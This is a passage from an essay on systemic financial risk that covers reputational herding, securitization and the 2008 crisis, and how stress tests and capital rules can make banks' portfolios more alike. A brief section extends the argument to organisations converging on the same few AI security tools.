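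Some evidence supports each half of the argument. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite a study by Brown and Dinc of failing large banks in 21 emerging markets in the 1990s, which found that governments delayed intervening when the country's other banks were also weak. This supports the claim about governments fairly directly. On the banks' behavior, they cite Luengnaruemitchai and Wilcox, who found that American banks' exposures to market risk clustered more closely when the industry was short of capital. Banks seeking rescue would be expected to cluster this way, but troubled banks might also cluster because they all retreat to the same few safe investments.

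### Being wrong alone

The people who make a bank's decisions have careers to protect. In his speech *The Greenspan Era*, Rajan (2005), then the IMF's research director, argued that investment managers herd because investors judge them against their peers. A manager who holds what the others hold can't do much worse than they do. If the market crashes, the manager can blame the crash and find a job at another fund.

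*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) modeled this idea formally. Managers who worry about their reputations may ignore what they know and copy others, which is sensible for them but wasteful for everyone else. The original argument relies on the assumption that good managers tend to see the same things and so make the same mistakes.

A bad call damages a manager's reputation much less when other managers make the same one. Suppose half of all managers are skilled. Skilled managers are wrong 20% of the time, all on the same occasions, while unskilled managers are wrong half the time, independently of everyone else. An employer who sees two managers make the same bad call should put the chance that each is skilled at 46%. If one was wrong and the other was right, the chance that the wrong one is skilled is only 13%.

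If skilled managers made their mistakes independently, the figure would be 29% in both cases, and this reason for copying would disappear. But Ottaviani and Sørensen, in a published comment on the model, showed that herding doesn't require correlated mistakes except in degenerate cases. The first manager's choice is evidence about which option is better, so a second manager who wants to look right may follow it anyway.

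The best evidence comes from stock analysts, whose forecasts can be checked against actual earnings. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that, after controlling for accuracy, inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over forecasts that departed from the consensus. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* models a related effect, in which people with strong reputations herd less because a bad outcome harms them less, and people with highly correlated information herd more.

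For banks, Acharya and Yorulmazer cite Guttentag and Herring's account of lending to developing countries before the debt crisis of 1982. By keeping their exposures similar, the banks made sure that any problem would affect the whole system. Regulators would then find it harder to blame any one bank, and governments would be more likely to step in. Fear of blame and hope of rescue were both reasons to make the same loans, so we can't tell from this episode which mattered more.

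### Rules that reward the same holdings

Banks can also become alike without watching one another. If a rule requires less capital for one kind of asset, that asset becomes cheaper for every bank to hold. Farhi and Tirole describe how commercial banks took advantage of gaps in the capital rules before 2007. The banks set up separate vehicles called conduits, which had almost no capital and borrowed for less than a month at a time. They promised to support the conduits if the conduits could no longer borrow. By January 2007 this short-term debt equaled 77% of Citibank's own capital and 201% of ABN Amro's.

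Shared risk models have a similar effect. Banks that estimate value at risk from the same recent prices will find the same assets attractive while markets are calm, and will all see them as dangerous at the same time when prices start to swing. Tasca and Battiston cite work by Danielsson and Zigrand in which strict value-at-risk limits make prices more volatile.

### Which motives AI defenders share

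The basic externality probably carries over to AI defense. A hospital choosing a security tool will ask how well the tool protects the hospital. It has little reason to ask whether every other hospital in the region uses the same one, although an attack that closed them all would leave patients without a hospital nearby.

The best-documented reason defenders choose the same products is that some are better. Mosk's comparison of firms with and without Anthropic's Mythos model suggests that access greatly increased the number of flaws they found, so a company that wants the same result has good reason to want the same model. The largest vendors may also be cheaper, since they can spread development costs over more customers, and they see more attacks to learn from. A careful defender might use models from three leading companies instead of one, but if there are only a few leading companies,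 other careful defenders will choose the same three. Bimpikis and Tahbaz-Salehi's result depends on the same kind of overlap, in their case among the assets that institutions hold.

The law also rewards common practice. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defense against some lawsuits over data breaches if their security program reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The new federal policy on synthetic DNA goes further by requiring funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders. But a framework can require access controls and backups without naming a product, so two companies can comply with quite different tools. A government catalog of recommended AI models, like the one Aspen Digital wants, would leave less room for variety.

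Where no statute applies, American courts generally treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care, which gives defenders a reason to follow it. But it isn't a complete defense. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tug companies supplied them. Courts may plausibly come to treat AI security tools as they treated radios. If they do, defenders will feel pressure to adopt such tools, though not necessarily to choose the same ones.

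Cyber insurers' questionnaires put pressure on companies to adopt particular protections. Applicants commonly have to say whether they use multifactor authentication, for example, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a customer's policy, alleging that the customer had misstated its use of multifactor authentication, and the customer agreed to the cancellation. This pressure is documented, but any similar pressure toward particular AI models is only plausible. Unlike banks, insurers also have a reason of their own to want some variety, because an insurer with thousands of customers on the same tool would have to pay all of them if the tool failed.

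Lighter blame is a plausible motive but much less well supported. A security chief whose company falls to an attack through a widely used product can point to all the other companies it hit, while one who chose an obscure product has to explain the choice. The evidence for this motive comes from bankers and stock analysts, and security chiefs may behave differently. Boards can check a fund manager's results every quarter, but they can't easily tell whether a year without a breach reflects skill or luck. That probably makes a conventional choice more attractive, because the board has little else to judge by. If security chiefs also get their advice from the same few AI models, their information will be highly correlated, and *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* predicts more copying in that case.

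The hope of rescue seems to be the weakest motive, because governments sometimes help a victim of a cyberattack even when it fails alone. In 2025 the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to Jaguar Land Rover after an attack stopped its factories, which looks more like "too big to fail" than "too many to fail". The hope of faster technical help is a more believable motive. When a flaw affects thousands of customers, the vendor has a strong reason to fix it quickly and other users will share workarounds, while the only local user of a rare product may have to wait. A defender could reasonably prefer the popular product for that reason, even knowing that it makes a joint failure more likely.

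## How much of the 2008 crisis diversification explains

American house prices stopped rising in 2006 and then fell. Subprime borrowers, who had poor credit records, defaulted in growing numbers, and securities built from their loans lost value. In August 2007 investors began refusing to finance the vehicles that held such securities, and in September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. By April 2009, when Haldane gave his speech contrasting diversification with diversity, 23 of the largest European and American banks had lost at least 90% of their market value in little over two years. Governments had provided more than £5 trillion in loans, capital and guarantees.

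The crisis looks like Wagner's result on a large scale because so many banks were in trouble at once. On this account, each bank had made itself safer by spreading its credit risk (the risk that borrowers won't repay), mainly through securitization, and the banks had ended up sharing that risk.

### Making safe notes from risky loans

To securitize loans, a bank moves them into a separate legal entity, which sells investors claims on the borrowers' payments. The claims usually come in senior and junior slices, as in van Oordt's version of the two-bank model. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) illustrates this with two loans, each with a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing.

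The entity holds both loans, worth $1 each, and issues two $1 notes. The junior note loses its money if either loan defaults, and the senior note only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior note fails 1% of the time and the junior note 19%, so half the money is now in a note much safer than the original loans. If the defaults are perfectly correlated, both notes fail 10% of the time, so the senior note is no safer than the loans. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the senior note's risk from 1% to 1.9%, while the junior note's risk hardly changes.

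Adding loans makes the results look better still. With three independent loans and three notes, the safest note fails 0.1% of the time, the middle one 2.8% and the riskiest 27.1%. Banks could also combine two junior notes from separate pools and issue two new notes against them, and the new senior note would fail only 3.6% of the time. Notes backed by pools of debt are called collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs, and repackaging them this way produces a "CDO-squared".

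All these figures rest on an estimate of correlation. Rating agencies had spent most of their history judging companies one at a time, which doesn't require estimating correlation. They also needed great precision, because the ten investment-grade ratings cover default rates from just 0.02% to 0.75% a year. By mid-2007, 37,000 American structured issues had the top rating, AAA. About 60% of structured products worldwide had that rating, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds. In 2007 alone, Moody's downgraded 14% of the AAA slices of CDOs built from asset-backed securities.

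Coval and colleagues also point out that slicing changes when a security defaults as well as how often, and the timing matters more for joint failure. Suppose each loan has a 5% chance of default in nine years out of ten and a 55% chance in the tenth, a slump. The average is still 10%. Within any one year, the loans default independently.

| | Default risk in a normal year | Default risk in a slump | Average | Share of defaults that fall in slumps |
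|---|---|---|---|---|
| One loan | 5% | 55% | 10% | 55% |
| Senior note on two loans | 0.25% | 30% | 3.3% | 93% |
| Senior note on three loans | 0.01% | 17% | 1.7% | 99% |

A senior note is safer than a loan, but its remaining risk is almost entirely the risk of a slump. The diversified banks in Tasca and Battiston's model also face most of their remaining risk in bad times.

The bank with $100 of assets and $10 of capital could buy 100 senior notes of $1 each, from 100 different two-loan pools. If it assumes that all the loans are independent, it will calculate that more than ten notes fail together about once in 160 million years. In fact around 30 of the notes fail in every slump, and the share would be about the same if they came from a thousand pools. The bank therefore fails one year in ten, at the same time as every other bank that has done this.

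### Dispersed risk, or the same risk everywhere

In the spring of 2006, the International Monetary Fund's executive directors agreed that dispersing credit risk through this trade had helped make the financial system "more resilient and stable", according to the IMF's *Summing Up by the Chairman* (2006). The IMF's *Transcript of a Press Conference on the Global Financial Stability Report* (2006) records the view that the near-term outlook for stability was "as good as it gets".

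The reasoning was sound if the risk had moved to a wide range of investors who could bear it. The directors knew they couldn't check this, and complained of a "paucity of information" about where the risks had gone. They also noted that these markets had developed in good times and had never been through a severe downturn. They identified subprime mortgages as the main worry in American housing, but judged that such weaknesses were unlikely to threaten the whole system.

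Some of the risk had only moved from one bank to another. Banks can keep a loan but pass on its credit risk by buying a credit default swap, a contract in which the seller compensates the buyer if the borrower defaults. *Systemic Risk and Regulation* (Allen and Gale, 2007) reproduces a survey from the end of 2001 in which banks bought 52% of credit protection and also sold 39% of it, more than any other kind of institution. Insurers came next, with 33% of sales. Baur and Joossens (2005) had warned in *The effect of credit risk transfer on financial stability*, a year before the IMF's report, that securitization could raise systemic risk by moving risk to unregulated investors with less capital and by linking the banks that bought the resulting securities.

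Three years after the IMF's report, Haldane described the same trade as a cause of the collapse. He thought selling credit risk had made the system harder to understand, because nobody could trace who would finally bear a loss. The documents behind a single CDO-squared ran to more than a billion pages. Meanwhile, savings cooperatives had turned into commercial banks, commercial banks had moved into investment banking, and investment banks had set up what were in effect hedge funds. In a later talk, *What Can Finance Learn?*, Haldane (2012) put the IMF's optimistic sentence on a slide headed "Ignoring connectivity".

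As evidence of growing similarity, he reports that the average correlation between the returns of banks, insurers, hedge funds and the largest financial conglomerates stayed above 0.9 between 2004 and 2007. The average correlation between different hedge fund strategies rose from roughly zero at the turn of the century to about 0.35 by 2008. But these are correlations of returns, and quite different portfolios can all rise together in a long boom. The hedge fund figure also extends into the crisis, when most risky assets were falling. Testing whether diversification had made institutions alike requires evidence of what happened when they diversified, or of what they owned.

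### What happened when banks began to sell credit risk

*Credit risk transfer activities and systemic risk* (Wagner and Nijskens, 2011) tracks banks' share prices before and after they first transferred credit risk. One group of 35 banks issued a collateralized loan obligation, a CDO made from loans to companies, and another group of 38 began trading credit default swaps. The data end in 2005 for one group and 2006 for the other, so the crisis can't have influenced the results.

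The study measures each bank's beta, which describes how strongly its shares move with the stock market as a whole. If the market falls by 1%, a share with a beta of 1 tends to fall by 1% too. Beta has two components:

beta = correlation with the market × (volatility of the bank's shares ÷ volatility of the market)

In the version of the study in *Bank risk, bailouts and ambiguity* (Nijskens, 2012), a bank's beta fell for a few months after its first loan securitization, as one would expect after it removed loans from its books. Beta then rose to 0.21 above its original level of about 0.84. For banks that began trading swaps, the lasting increase was 0.06. All of the increase came from correlation, while the banks' volatility fell relative to the market's.

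This is close to what Wagner's theory predicts. Banks got rid of risks specific to their own borrowers, and kept or bought in exchange risks that followed the wider economy. Franke and Krahnen (2005), in *Default Risk Sharing Between Banks and Markets*, also found that European banks' betas rose after they issued CDOs. Betas fell at similar banks that didn't securitize loans, so the rise wasn't just an industry-wide trend.

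There are still reasons for caution. Banks chose when to start securitizing, and a plan to expand into riskier markets might have led a bank both to securitize its loans and to become more correlated with the economy. The effect was also uneven. Of the 35 banks that securitized loans, 21 were European, and their beta rose by only 0.04. Most of the effect therefore came from the other 14, nearly all of them North American or Japanese. Finally, a stronger correlation with the stock market is only indirect evidence that banks would fail together.

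### What banks owned

In *Asset Commonality and Systemic Risk Among Large Banks in the United States*, Blei and Ergashev (2014) looked at balance sheets instead. They sorted the assets of 55 American banking groups, each with at least $50 billion in assets, into 17 classes and tracked them quarterly from 2001 to early 2013. For each group, they calculated how concentrated its portfolio was and how much it differed from the combined portfolio of all the groups. The largest and most diversified banks differed least from the combined portfolio. An index of overlap built from these data rose before the crisis.

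The link between diversification and overlap is partly arithmetic. If the combined portfolio were spread evenly over all 17 classes, a bank's distance from it would depend only on how concentrated the bank was. The biggest banks also make up much of the combined portfolio, so they are bound to resemble it. This arithmetic is arguably Wagner's point, since there are only so many kinds of asset to diversify into. Still, diversification doesn't have to produce overlap. The investment banks and brokers in the sample were highly diversified, yet their portfolios were quite different from the rest.

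Blei and Ergashev also lacked the data to include assets that banks kept off their balance sheets. Those assets turned out to be important in 2007.

León, Liu and Renneboog (2022), in *Banking Stability*, compared 74 American banking groups from 2000 to 2021 on 365 items from their accounts, covering how they raised money as well as how they invested it. They related each group's dissimilarity from the others to an estimate of how much capital it would lack in a long market slump. A group that was 1% more dissimilar had an estimated shortfall about 0.29% smaller. An increase in dissimilarity of one standard deviation, a typical difference between groups, corresponded to a shortfall about 5% smaller, or $59 million for the average group. The theory predicts an effect in this direction, but the effect is modest, and the outcome is an estimate of vulnerability rather than a count of failures.

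León and colleagues found that the groups, especially the largest ones, had grown more alike before the crisis of 2007–2009. The groups had also grown more alike before the 2020 recession, and León and colleagues suggest that growing similarity could serve as an early warning. But a virus caused the 2020 recession, so the growing similarity before it seems more likely to be a coincidence than evidence that the warning works.

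*Systemic Risk and Portfolio Diversification* (Raykov, 2021) tests diversification more directly, because it uses Canadian banks' actual daily positions. It covers their trading between 2003 and 2011 in 113 futures contracts, which are bets on future interest rates and share prices. The big banks at the core of the system were more diversified than the others, and their positions overlapped more. During the crisis, positions became even more similar, and this had more to do with diversification than with banks concentrating in the same contract.

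Yet the banks' returns on these positions did not become more correlated. The crisis disrupted the usual relationships between contracts, with some correlations falling by as much as 19 percentage points. This roughly cancelled the effect of the banks' more similar positions, and the risk of simultaneous losses in this market declined slightly even as each bank's own risk rose. Futures on Canadian interest rates and shares had little to do with American mortgages, so the result doesn't rule out diversification as a cause of the 2008 crisis. It does show that overlap between portfolios doesn't reliably predict joint losses unless one also knows how the underlying assets will behave.

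### The risk that stayed in the banks

On a rival account, banks hadn't spread their risk at all. The best evidence comes from conduits, the thinly capitalized vehicles that Farhi and Tirole described. In *Securitization without risk transfer*, Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013) assembled data on all conduits from 2001 to 2009. Conduits bought assets that matured in three to five years and financed them with short-term debt called commercial paper. In July 2007 investors held $1.3 trillion of this debt, more than they held in US Treasury bills.

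Most of the buyers were money market funds, which want safety and bought the commercial paper because banks promised to support it. Regulators treated the most common form of promise as a guarantee of ready cash rather than a guarantee against loss, and required at most a tenth of the capital that a bank would have needed to hold the same assets on its own balance sheet. In practice, the promise also covered almost every loss. Banks in Spain and Portugal, where regulators allowed no such reduction in capital, sponsored no conduits.

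When the assets lost value, the losses came back to the banks. Only 2.5% of the paper outstanding in July 2007 defaulted by the end of 2008, and every investor with the common form of guarantee got all their money back. Acharya and colleagues estimate that the banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion. Stock market investors seem to have understood quickly that the banks would bear the losses. In the three days around the start of the run, the stock of a bank whose conduits were as large as its capital did about 1.1% worse than the stock of a bank with none. In a 2010 draft of the study, Acharya and colleagues wrote that banks had used conduits "to concentrate, rather than disperse, financial risks".

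Banks still pass on credit risk, and it is still hard to be sure how far from the banks that risk ends up. Osberghaus finds that euro area banks are more likely to sell synthetic risk transfers, today's version of the practice, to investors they also lend to. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) considers the dangers modest so far but thinks they could grow with the market.

A portfolio of many American mortgage securities is still concentrated if a few events could ruin it, as the example of the 100 senior notes shows. Many banks judged diversification by the number of securities instead. A defender of the diversification account could answer that the conduits were themselves diversified, since they typically held a mixture of highly rated securities from many sources. This isn't much of a defense, because the same events could still ruin many of those securities together.

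### Runs, fire sales and fear

Common exposure alone doesn't explain how fast the crisis moved. On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their American mortgage securities. Within a day, the premium that conduits paid on overnight paper over the interbank rate rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. By December, outstanding paper had fallen from $1.3 trillion to $833 billion. Mortgage defaults had been rising all year and did not jump that day, but lenders who could pull out at a few weeks' notice decided to do so.

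A run of this kind can destroy an institution that never owned the troubled asset. Northern Rock, a British bank, lent mainly to domestic homebuyers and had almost no exposure to American subprime loans. But it relied heavily on wholesale investors for funding, and when they stopped lending in August 2007, it had to ask the Bank of England for support.

Losses also spread through fire sales. Suppose a bank has $100 of securities and $10 of capital, and wants to keep its assets at ten times its capital. If prices fall by 3%, it has $97 of securities and $7 of capital, so it must sell $27 of securities to restore that ratio. If the sale pushes prices down by another 3%, a second bank with the same holdings has lost almost $6 of its $10 of capital, although it has never dealt with the first bank. The second bank may then have to sell as well. Haldane names these distress sales, along with banks'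 hoarding of cash, as defining features of the crisis, but he doesn't measure how much of the damage they did.

Direct losses from one firm's failure to pay another were smaller than people feared. Traders believed Lehman was a party to about $5 trillion of credit default swaps. After its bankruptcy, net payouts on swaps that insured against Lehman's own default came to only about $5 billion. Some direct losses did matter. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund, held $785 million of Lehman's debt. When it announced that its shares were worth less than a dollar, investors rushed to withdraw from other funds, and most of the harm came from those withdrawals rather than from the loss itself.

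Resemblance alone could provoke that reaction. Blei and Ergashev give the example of Lehman and Bear Stearns, an investment bank that nearly collapsed in March 2008. The two had few dealings with each other, but they were similar firms, so investors took trouble at one as a sign of trouble at the other.

### What each explanation accounts for

Beale and his colleagues did not claim that their model of shared diversification explained the crisis, and the evidence supports their caution. None of these studies estimates how much of the damage each cause did. But individual failures can help distinguish the causes, because each cause left different signs.

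Shared diversification best explains how far the crisis reached. IKB, a bank in Düsseldorf, lent mainly to medium-sized German companies, but it had also sponsored a conduit that bought securities linked to American mortgages. It needed a rescue at the end of July 2007, before the run on conduits had fully begun. If IKB had stuck to German companies, a fall in house prices in California and Florida would not have hurt it. This is the mechanism in Wagner's model, in which a bank fails because of an asset it bought to spread its risk. The share-price and balance-sheet studies suggest that many banks had moved in the same direction before 2007, though only modestly.

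Shared concentration explains more of the losses themselves. Washington Mutual, which failed in September 2008, specialized in American home loans and had never diversified far from them. The banks behind the large conduits had kept a risk they were supposed to have sold, and they held very little capital against it. If they had passed it on to pension funds and other long-term investors around the world, the loss of $68 billion to $204 billion would have hurt many people but probably wouldn't have started a banking crisis. In this respect, the IMF's directors were wrong more about whether the risk had been passed on than about the benefit of passing it on.

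The damage far exceeded the original losses because trouble spread from firm to firm. Haldane calls the subprime shock rather modest by the standards of global finance, yet the IMF cut its forecast for world growth in 2009 by more than five percentage points after Lehman failed. Whether differences between banks' portfolios help depends on how trouble spreads. Kobayashi's simulations suggest that they offer no protection when failures pass easily from bank to bank through loans. They do help against fire sales, which hurt only those who own the assets being sold, and against panics like the one that linked Bear Stearns and Lehman, which spread between firms that look alike. Since direct losses on Lehman were small, more variety among the banks would probably have slowed the crisis, but it wouldn't have saved a bank like Northern Rock, which needed lenders who couldn't all withdraw at once.

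## Macroprudential regulation and its effect on similarity

*Taking Systemic Risk Seriously in Financial Regulation* (Henderson and Spindler, 2017) reports that federal examiners spent more than 160,000 hours supervising Washington Mutual in the years before it failed. Their job was to judge whether that one bank was sound. Economists call this approach microprudential regulation. It assumes that a system of sound banks will be sound, and the first two Basel Accords, the international agreements on bank capital, were based on that assumption.

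In *The paradox of perfect supervision*, Danielsson calls it a fallacy of composition to assume that the system is safe if each bank is safe, because a bank that saves itself through a fire sale harms others that own the same assets. After 2008, governments therefore also asked regulators to keep the system working even when some of its members were in trouble. Most of the instruments they adopted act on bank size or credit growth, and few were designed to act on how similar banks are.

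### Buffers, surcharges and plans for failure

Regulators usually state capital requirements as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total that counts each asset in proportion to its supposed risk. If a bank has $50 of government bonds with a weight of zero and $50 of company loans with a weight of 100%, its risk-weighted assets are $50. A 2% requirement then means the bank needs $1 of capital.

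The countercyclical capital buffer adds to this requirement when lending grows unusually fast. Under the international guide, the buffer is zero until a country's ratio of credit to GDP is two percentage points above its long-term trend, then rises steadily to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets at ten points above. National regulators can and do depart from the guide. The Bank of England cut its buffer from 1% to zero in March 2020 and had raised it to 2% by July 2023. As of 2025, the Federal Reserve had never set one above zero.

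This buffer acts on the credit cycle, but cutting it in a crisis also reduces the harm that similar banks do to one another. In the earlier fire-sale example, a bank with $97 of securities and $7 of capital had to sell $27 of them to restore a 10% capital ratio. If the regulator cuts the requirement to 7.5%, the bank has to sell less than $4, so prices fall much less for other banks that hold the same securities.

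Surcharges for globally important banks act mostly on size and connections. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities, has listed these banks since 2011, scoring them on size, links to other institutions, complexity, cross-border business and how hard their services would be to replace. 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026) reports that the list of November 25, 2026 has 29 banks. Sixteen are in the lowest group, with a surcharge of 1%, while seven have a surcharge of 1.5% and five have one of 2%. JPMorgan Chase is alone in the fourth group, and the fifth is empty. BNP Paribas moved up a group and Mitsubishi UFJ moved down, and changes in complexity affected the scores most.

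None of the five categories measures whether a bank's assets resemble those of other banks. If a regulator split one of the listed banks into twenty small banks with identical portfolios, each would score far lower than the original, and probably none would owe a surcharge. But a loss on those portfolios large enough to ruin one bank would ruin all twenty.

Resolution plans are meant to make a large bank's failure less damaging. They set out which parts of the bank should keep running, which could be sold and who would take the losses. The listed banks must also have enough capital and long-term debt to absorb those losses, generally at least 18% of risk-weighted assets. Authorities can cancel the debt or convert it into shares. In Wagner's model, these rules would reduce the cost of a failure without changing its probability. But a plan that depends on selling businesses to healthy rivals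 is least useful when banks fail together. When Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, the Swiss authorities set aside its resolution plan and arranged a takeover by UBS. They could do this only because UBS was much healthier.

### Measuring a bank's contribution

CoVaR, a measure proposed by the economists Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier in 2008, would catch the twenty small banks. It is the value at risk of the whole financial system given that a particular bank is in distress. The bank's contribution, ΔCoVaR, is CoVaR minus the system's value at risk when the bank is in its normal state.

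If losses follow a bell curve, the contribution has a simple formula:

ΔCoVaR = *z* × ρ × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between the bank's losses and the system's, σ is the volatility of the system's losses, and *z* is 2.33 for a 99% value at risk. The bank's own volatility doesn't appear in the formula. With σ at 2%, a bank with a correlation of 0.4 has a ΔCoVaR of about 1.9%, and a bank with a correlation of 0.8 has one of about 3.7%. So if diversification halves a bank's volatility while doubling its correlation with the system, the bank's own value at risk halves and its ΔCoVaR doubles.

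Researchers have used the measure to rank banks, for example in *Identifying the systemically important banks of Turkey with the CoVaR method*, but the FSB's surcharges don't depend on it. ΔCoVaR shows that a bank and the system get into trouble together, but not which harms the other. A small bank that follows the crowd can have a high ΔCoVaR even though its failure would harm nobody else. Charging it more might still be reasonable, since the crowd consists of such banks, but the charge would be hard to defend as payment for harm the bank caused. Estimates also rely on market prices, which can look reassuring just before a crisis.

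### What the instruments have achieved

Most studies of macroprudential policy test whether it restrains credit. Cerutti, Claessens and Laeven (2017) compared 119 countries from 2000 to 2013 and found that heavier use of these policies was associated with slower credit growth, especially in lending to households. The association was weaker in countries with deep and open financial systems, where borrowers can more easily borrow elsewhere. Countries tend to tighten policy when credit is already growing fast, which makes the effect harder to estimate.

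From 2000, Spain made banks set aside extra reserves in good years that they could use in bad ones. Jiménez and colleagues (2017) found that this smoothed the supply of credit and helped companies keep borrowing in the downturn. But it did not prevent a huge housing boom, and the reserves were too small for the losses that followed. Spain needed European money to rescue its banks in 2012.

We can infer little about joint failure from these results. A policy could slow credit growth at every bank and still leave them all with the same loans. It could also help a great deal without changing how similar the banks are, because a bank with more capital can survive a larger common shock.

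### How a shared test can produce shared portfolios

Of the macroprudential instruments, stress tests have the clearest effect on similarity. In the United States, each large bank reports its holdings to the Federal Reserve, which uses its own models to estimate how much capital the bank would have left after a severe recession. Two banks with the same holdings and capital get the same result. A bank that does badly faces limits on dividends, and since 2020 the result has also determined part of its capital requirement.

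This can make banks more alike. Suppose Banks A and B each have $100 of loans and $10 of capital. In the regulator's scenario, farm loans lose 10% and shipping loans lose 4%, and a bank passes if it has at least $4 of capital left. Bank B passes with $4.20. Bank A, with 80% of its loans in farming, would have only $1.20 left, so it cuts farm loans to a third of its total lending and lends the rest to shipping companies.

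| | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A's share in farming | 80% | 33% |
| Bank B's share in farming | 30% | 30% |
| Farming's share of both banks' loans | 55% | 32% |
| Bank A's loss if shipping loans alone lose 16% | $3.20 | $10.67 |
| Bank B's loss if shipping loans alone lose 16% | $11.20 | $11.20 |

Bank A now has a more even portfolio and would do better in the recession the regulator imagined. But the two banks' combined holdings, which were split almost evenly, now lean heavily towards shipping. If shipping has a bad year instead, both banks fail, whereas Bank A would previously have survived.

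Bräuning and Fillat (2020), in *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Bank Lending*, found this pattern in confidential data on individual loans. They followed 19 large American banks from 2011, when the tests were starting, to the end of 2016. The similarity of the banks' overall portfolios rose by about 6%. Their business loans became about 10% more similar by credit rating and by region, and about 5% more similar by industry. Large banks outside the tests showed no such trend. The typical tested bank became more diversified, but the tested banks' combined business loans became more concentrated by rating, region and industry.

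Banks with poor stress-test results tended to start out with portfolios unlike those of other banks. Afterwards they moved towards the portfolios of banks with good results, mainly by cutting the kinds of loans that lost most in the test scenario. Bräuning and Fillat compared loans from different banks to the same company, so weaker demand for credit can't explain the difference in lending. The cuts also hurt borrowers, as investment growth at companies that borrowed only from poorly performing banks fell by 14 percentage points more than at comparable companies.

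The tested banks were larger than the comparison banks and faced other new rules in the same years, which might also have changed their lending. The published version, *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Banks' Portfolio Similarity* (Bräuning and Fillat, 2025), partly answers this objection. It finds the same shift between assets that count equally towards ordinary capital requirements, so those requirements can't be the cause. It also finds that the tested banks' contributions to systemic risk rose. This is the best available evidence that a rule meant to protect the financial system made banks more alike, although it is hard to translate a 6% change in a similarity index into a change in the chance of joint failure.

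European tests seem to have had the opposite effect. *Gaming the test*, by Cuzzola, Barbieri and Hałaj, compares banks in the EU-wide tests of 2021 and 2023 with similar banks that did not take part. In a 2025 presentation of this work, Barbieri and colleagues reported that portfolios became less similar around the tests. Similarity first fell before the tests, while banks were improving their capital ratios in preparation. This may be because European banks estimate their own losses within limits set by the regulator, whereas the Federal Reserve runs the same models for every bank. But the US and European tests also took place a decade apart, in quite different economic conditions, so the difference in method may not be the reason.

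### Whether uniform supervision breeds fragility

Danielsson thinks the problem goes well beyond stress tests. Most banks now use the standard models in the current Basel agreement, so in a large shock they all have to reduce the same risks at once to follow the rules. He calls this danger endogenous because it comes from the banks' own behavior rather than an outside event. A rule aimed at a particular risk can increase that risk by leading banks to measure and respond to it in the same way. Meanwhile, other risks grow in areas that supervisors aren't watching.

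His essay explains why the effect should occur but doesn't estimate it. De Haan, Jin and Zhou (2019), in *Micro-prudential regulation and banks' systemic risk*, looked for the effect across countries. They measured how strongly each bank's shares respond to an extreme fall in the market, and split this into the bank's individual risk and its link to the rest of the system. If strict capital rules push banks into similar diversified portfolios, individual risk should fall while the link grows stronger.

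De Haan and colleagues found no reliable relationship between the strictness of capital rules and either individual risk or the link. Rules on cash and other liquid assets seemed to reduce individual risk after the crisis, with little effect on the link. The working paper gives conflicting accounts of how rules on entering the banking business affected risk after the crisis, so that result deserves little weight. Because a survey of written rules is a crude measure of what supervisors make banks do, the study may have missed a real effect. Still, the broad claim that microprudential regulation raises systemic risk by making banks alike has much weaker support than the narrower claim about American stress tests.

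Making single banks safer may also help the system directly. *Systemic risk and individual risk* (Yongoua Tchikanda, 2017) studied 83 banks in 17 EU countries from 1999 to 2013. Banks with a smaller cushion against swings in their own profits had higher SRISK, which measures how much capital a bank would lack in a financial crisis. This supports the older view that soundness starts with each bank. But SRISK depends on how indebted a bank already is, so a weak bank will tend to have high SRISK even if no other bank would fail at the same time.

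Wagner's two-bank model shows that capital rules can be worth having even if they make banks more alike. Banks that split their holdings evenly between two assets and each owe 0.10 fail together 2% of the time, against 1% for banks that each specialize in a different asset. If the regulator makes the diversified banks rely less on debt, so that each owes only 0.07, they fail together just under 1% of the time, and each is far safer than a specialist that owes 0.10. The same capital would reduce joint failures further if the banks also remained different.

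The crisis offers another reply to Danielsson. Spain and Portugal did not let banks hold less capital for conduits. If every country had done the same, regulation would have been more uniform, but banks would have shared less exposure to American mortgages. A common rule can make banks less alike if it blocks a dangerous position rather than steering them all into the same supposedly safe one.

The Financial Services Forum, the trade association for large American banks, replies in *Resilience Through Diversification* that stress test results from 2013 to 2026 show how well diversified the banks are. They probably are, but this doesn't address the objection. Bräuning and Fillat also found that the tested banks had become more diversified, and thought the danger was that they had done so in the same way.

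### Regulating similarity directly

Wagner's result implies that regulators should not lower a bank's capital requirement for diversifying. Many risk models produce this reduction automatically. If a bank's interest-rate positions would need $10 of capital alone and its share positions another $10, a model might set the total at only $12, because the two sets of positions seldom lose money at the same time.

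The Basel Committee's 2019 standard for trading risks gives banks about half of this reduction for diversifying across broad kinds of risk. In the example, the requirement would be $16, halfway between $12 and $20. The committee limited the reduction because correlations estimated in calm markets may not hold in a crisis, not because diversification makes banks alike. Abolishing the reduction would remove a reward for over-diversifying, but a bank in Wagner's model would still want to split its money equally.

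A regulator could target similarity more directly with a rule based on *D*, the average distance between portfolios in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. The rule could set a minimum distance or require less capital from banks whose portfolios differ more from the rest. In the paper's two-bank example, the best distance was about 0.6, with each bank keeping 80% of its money in its own asset.

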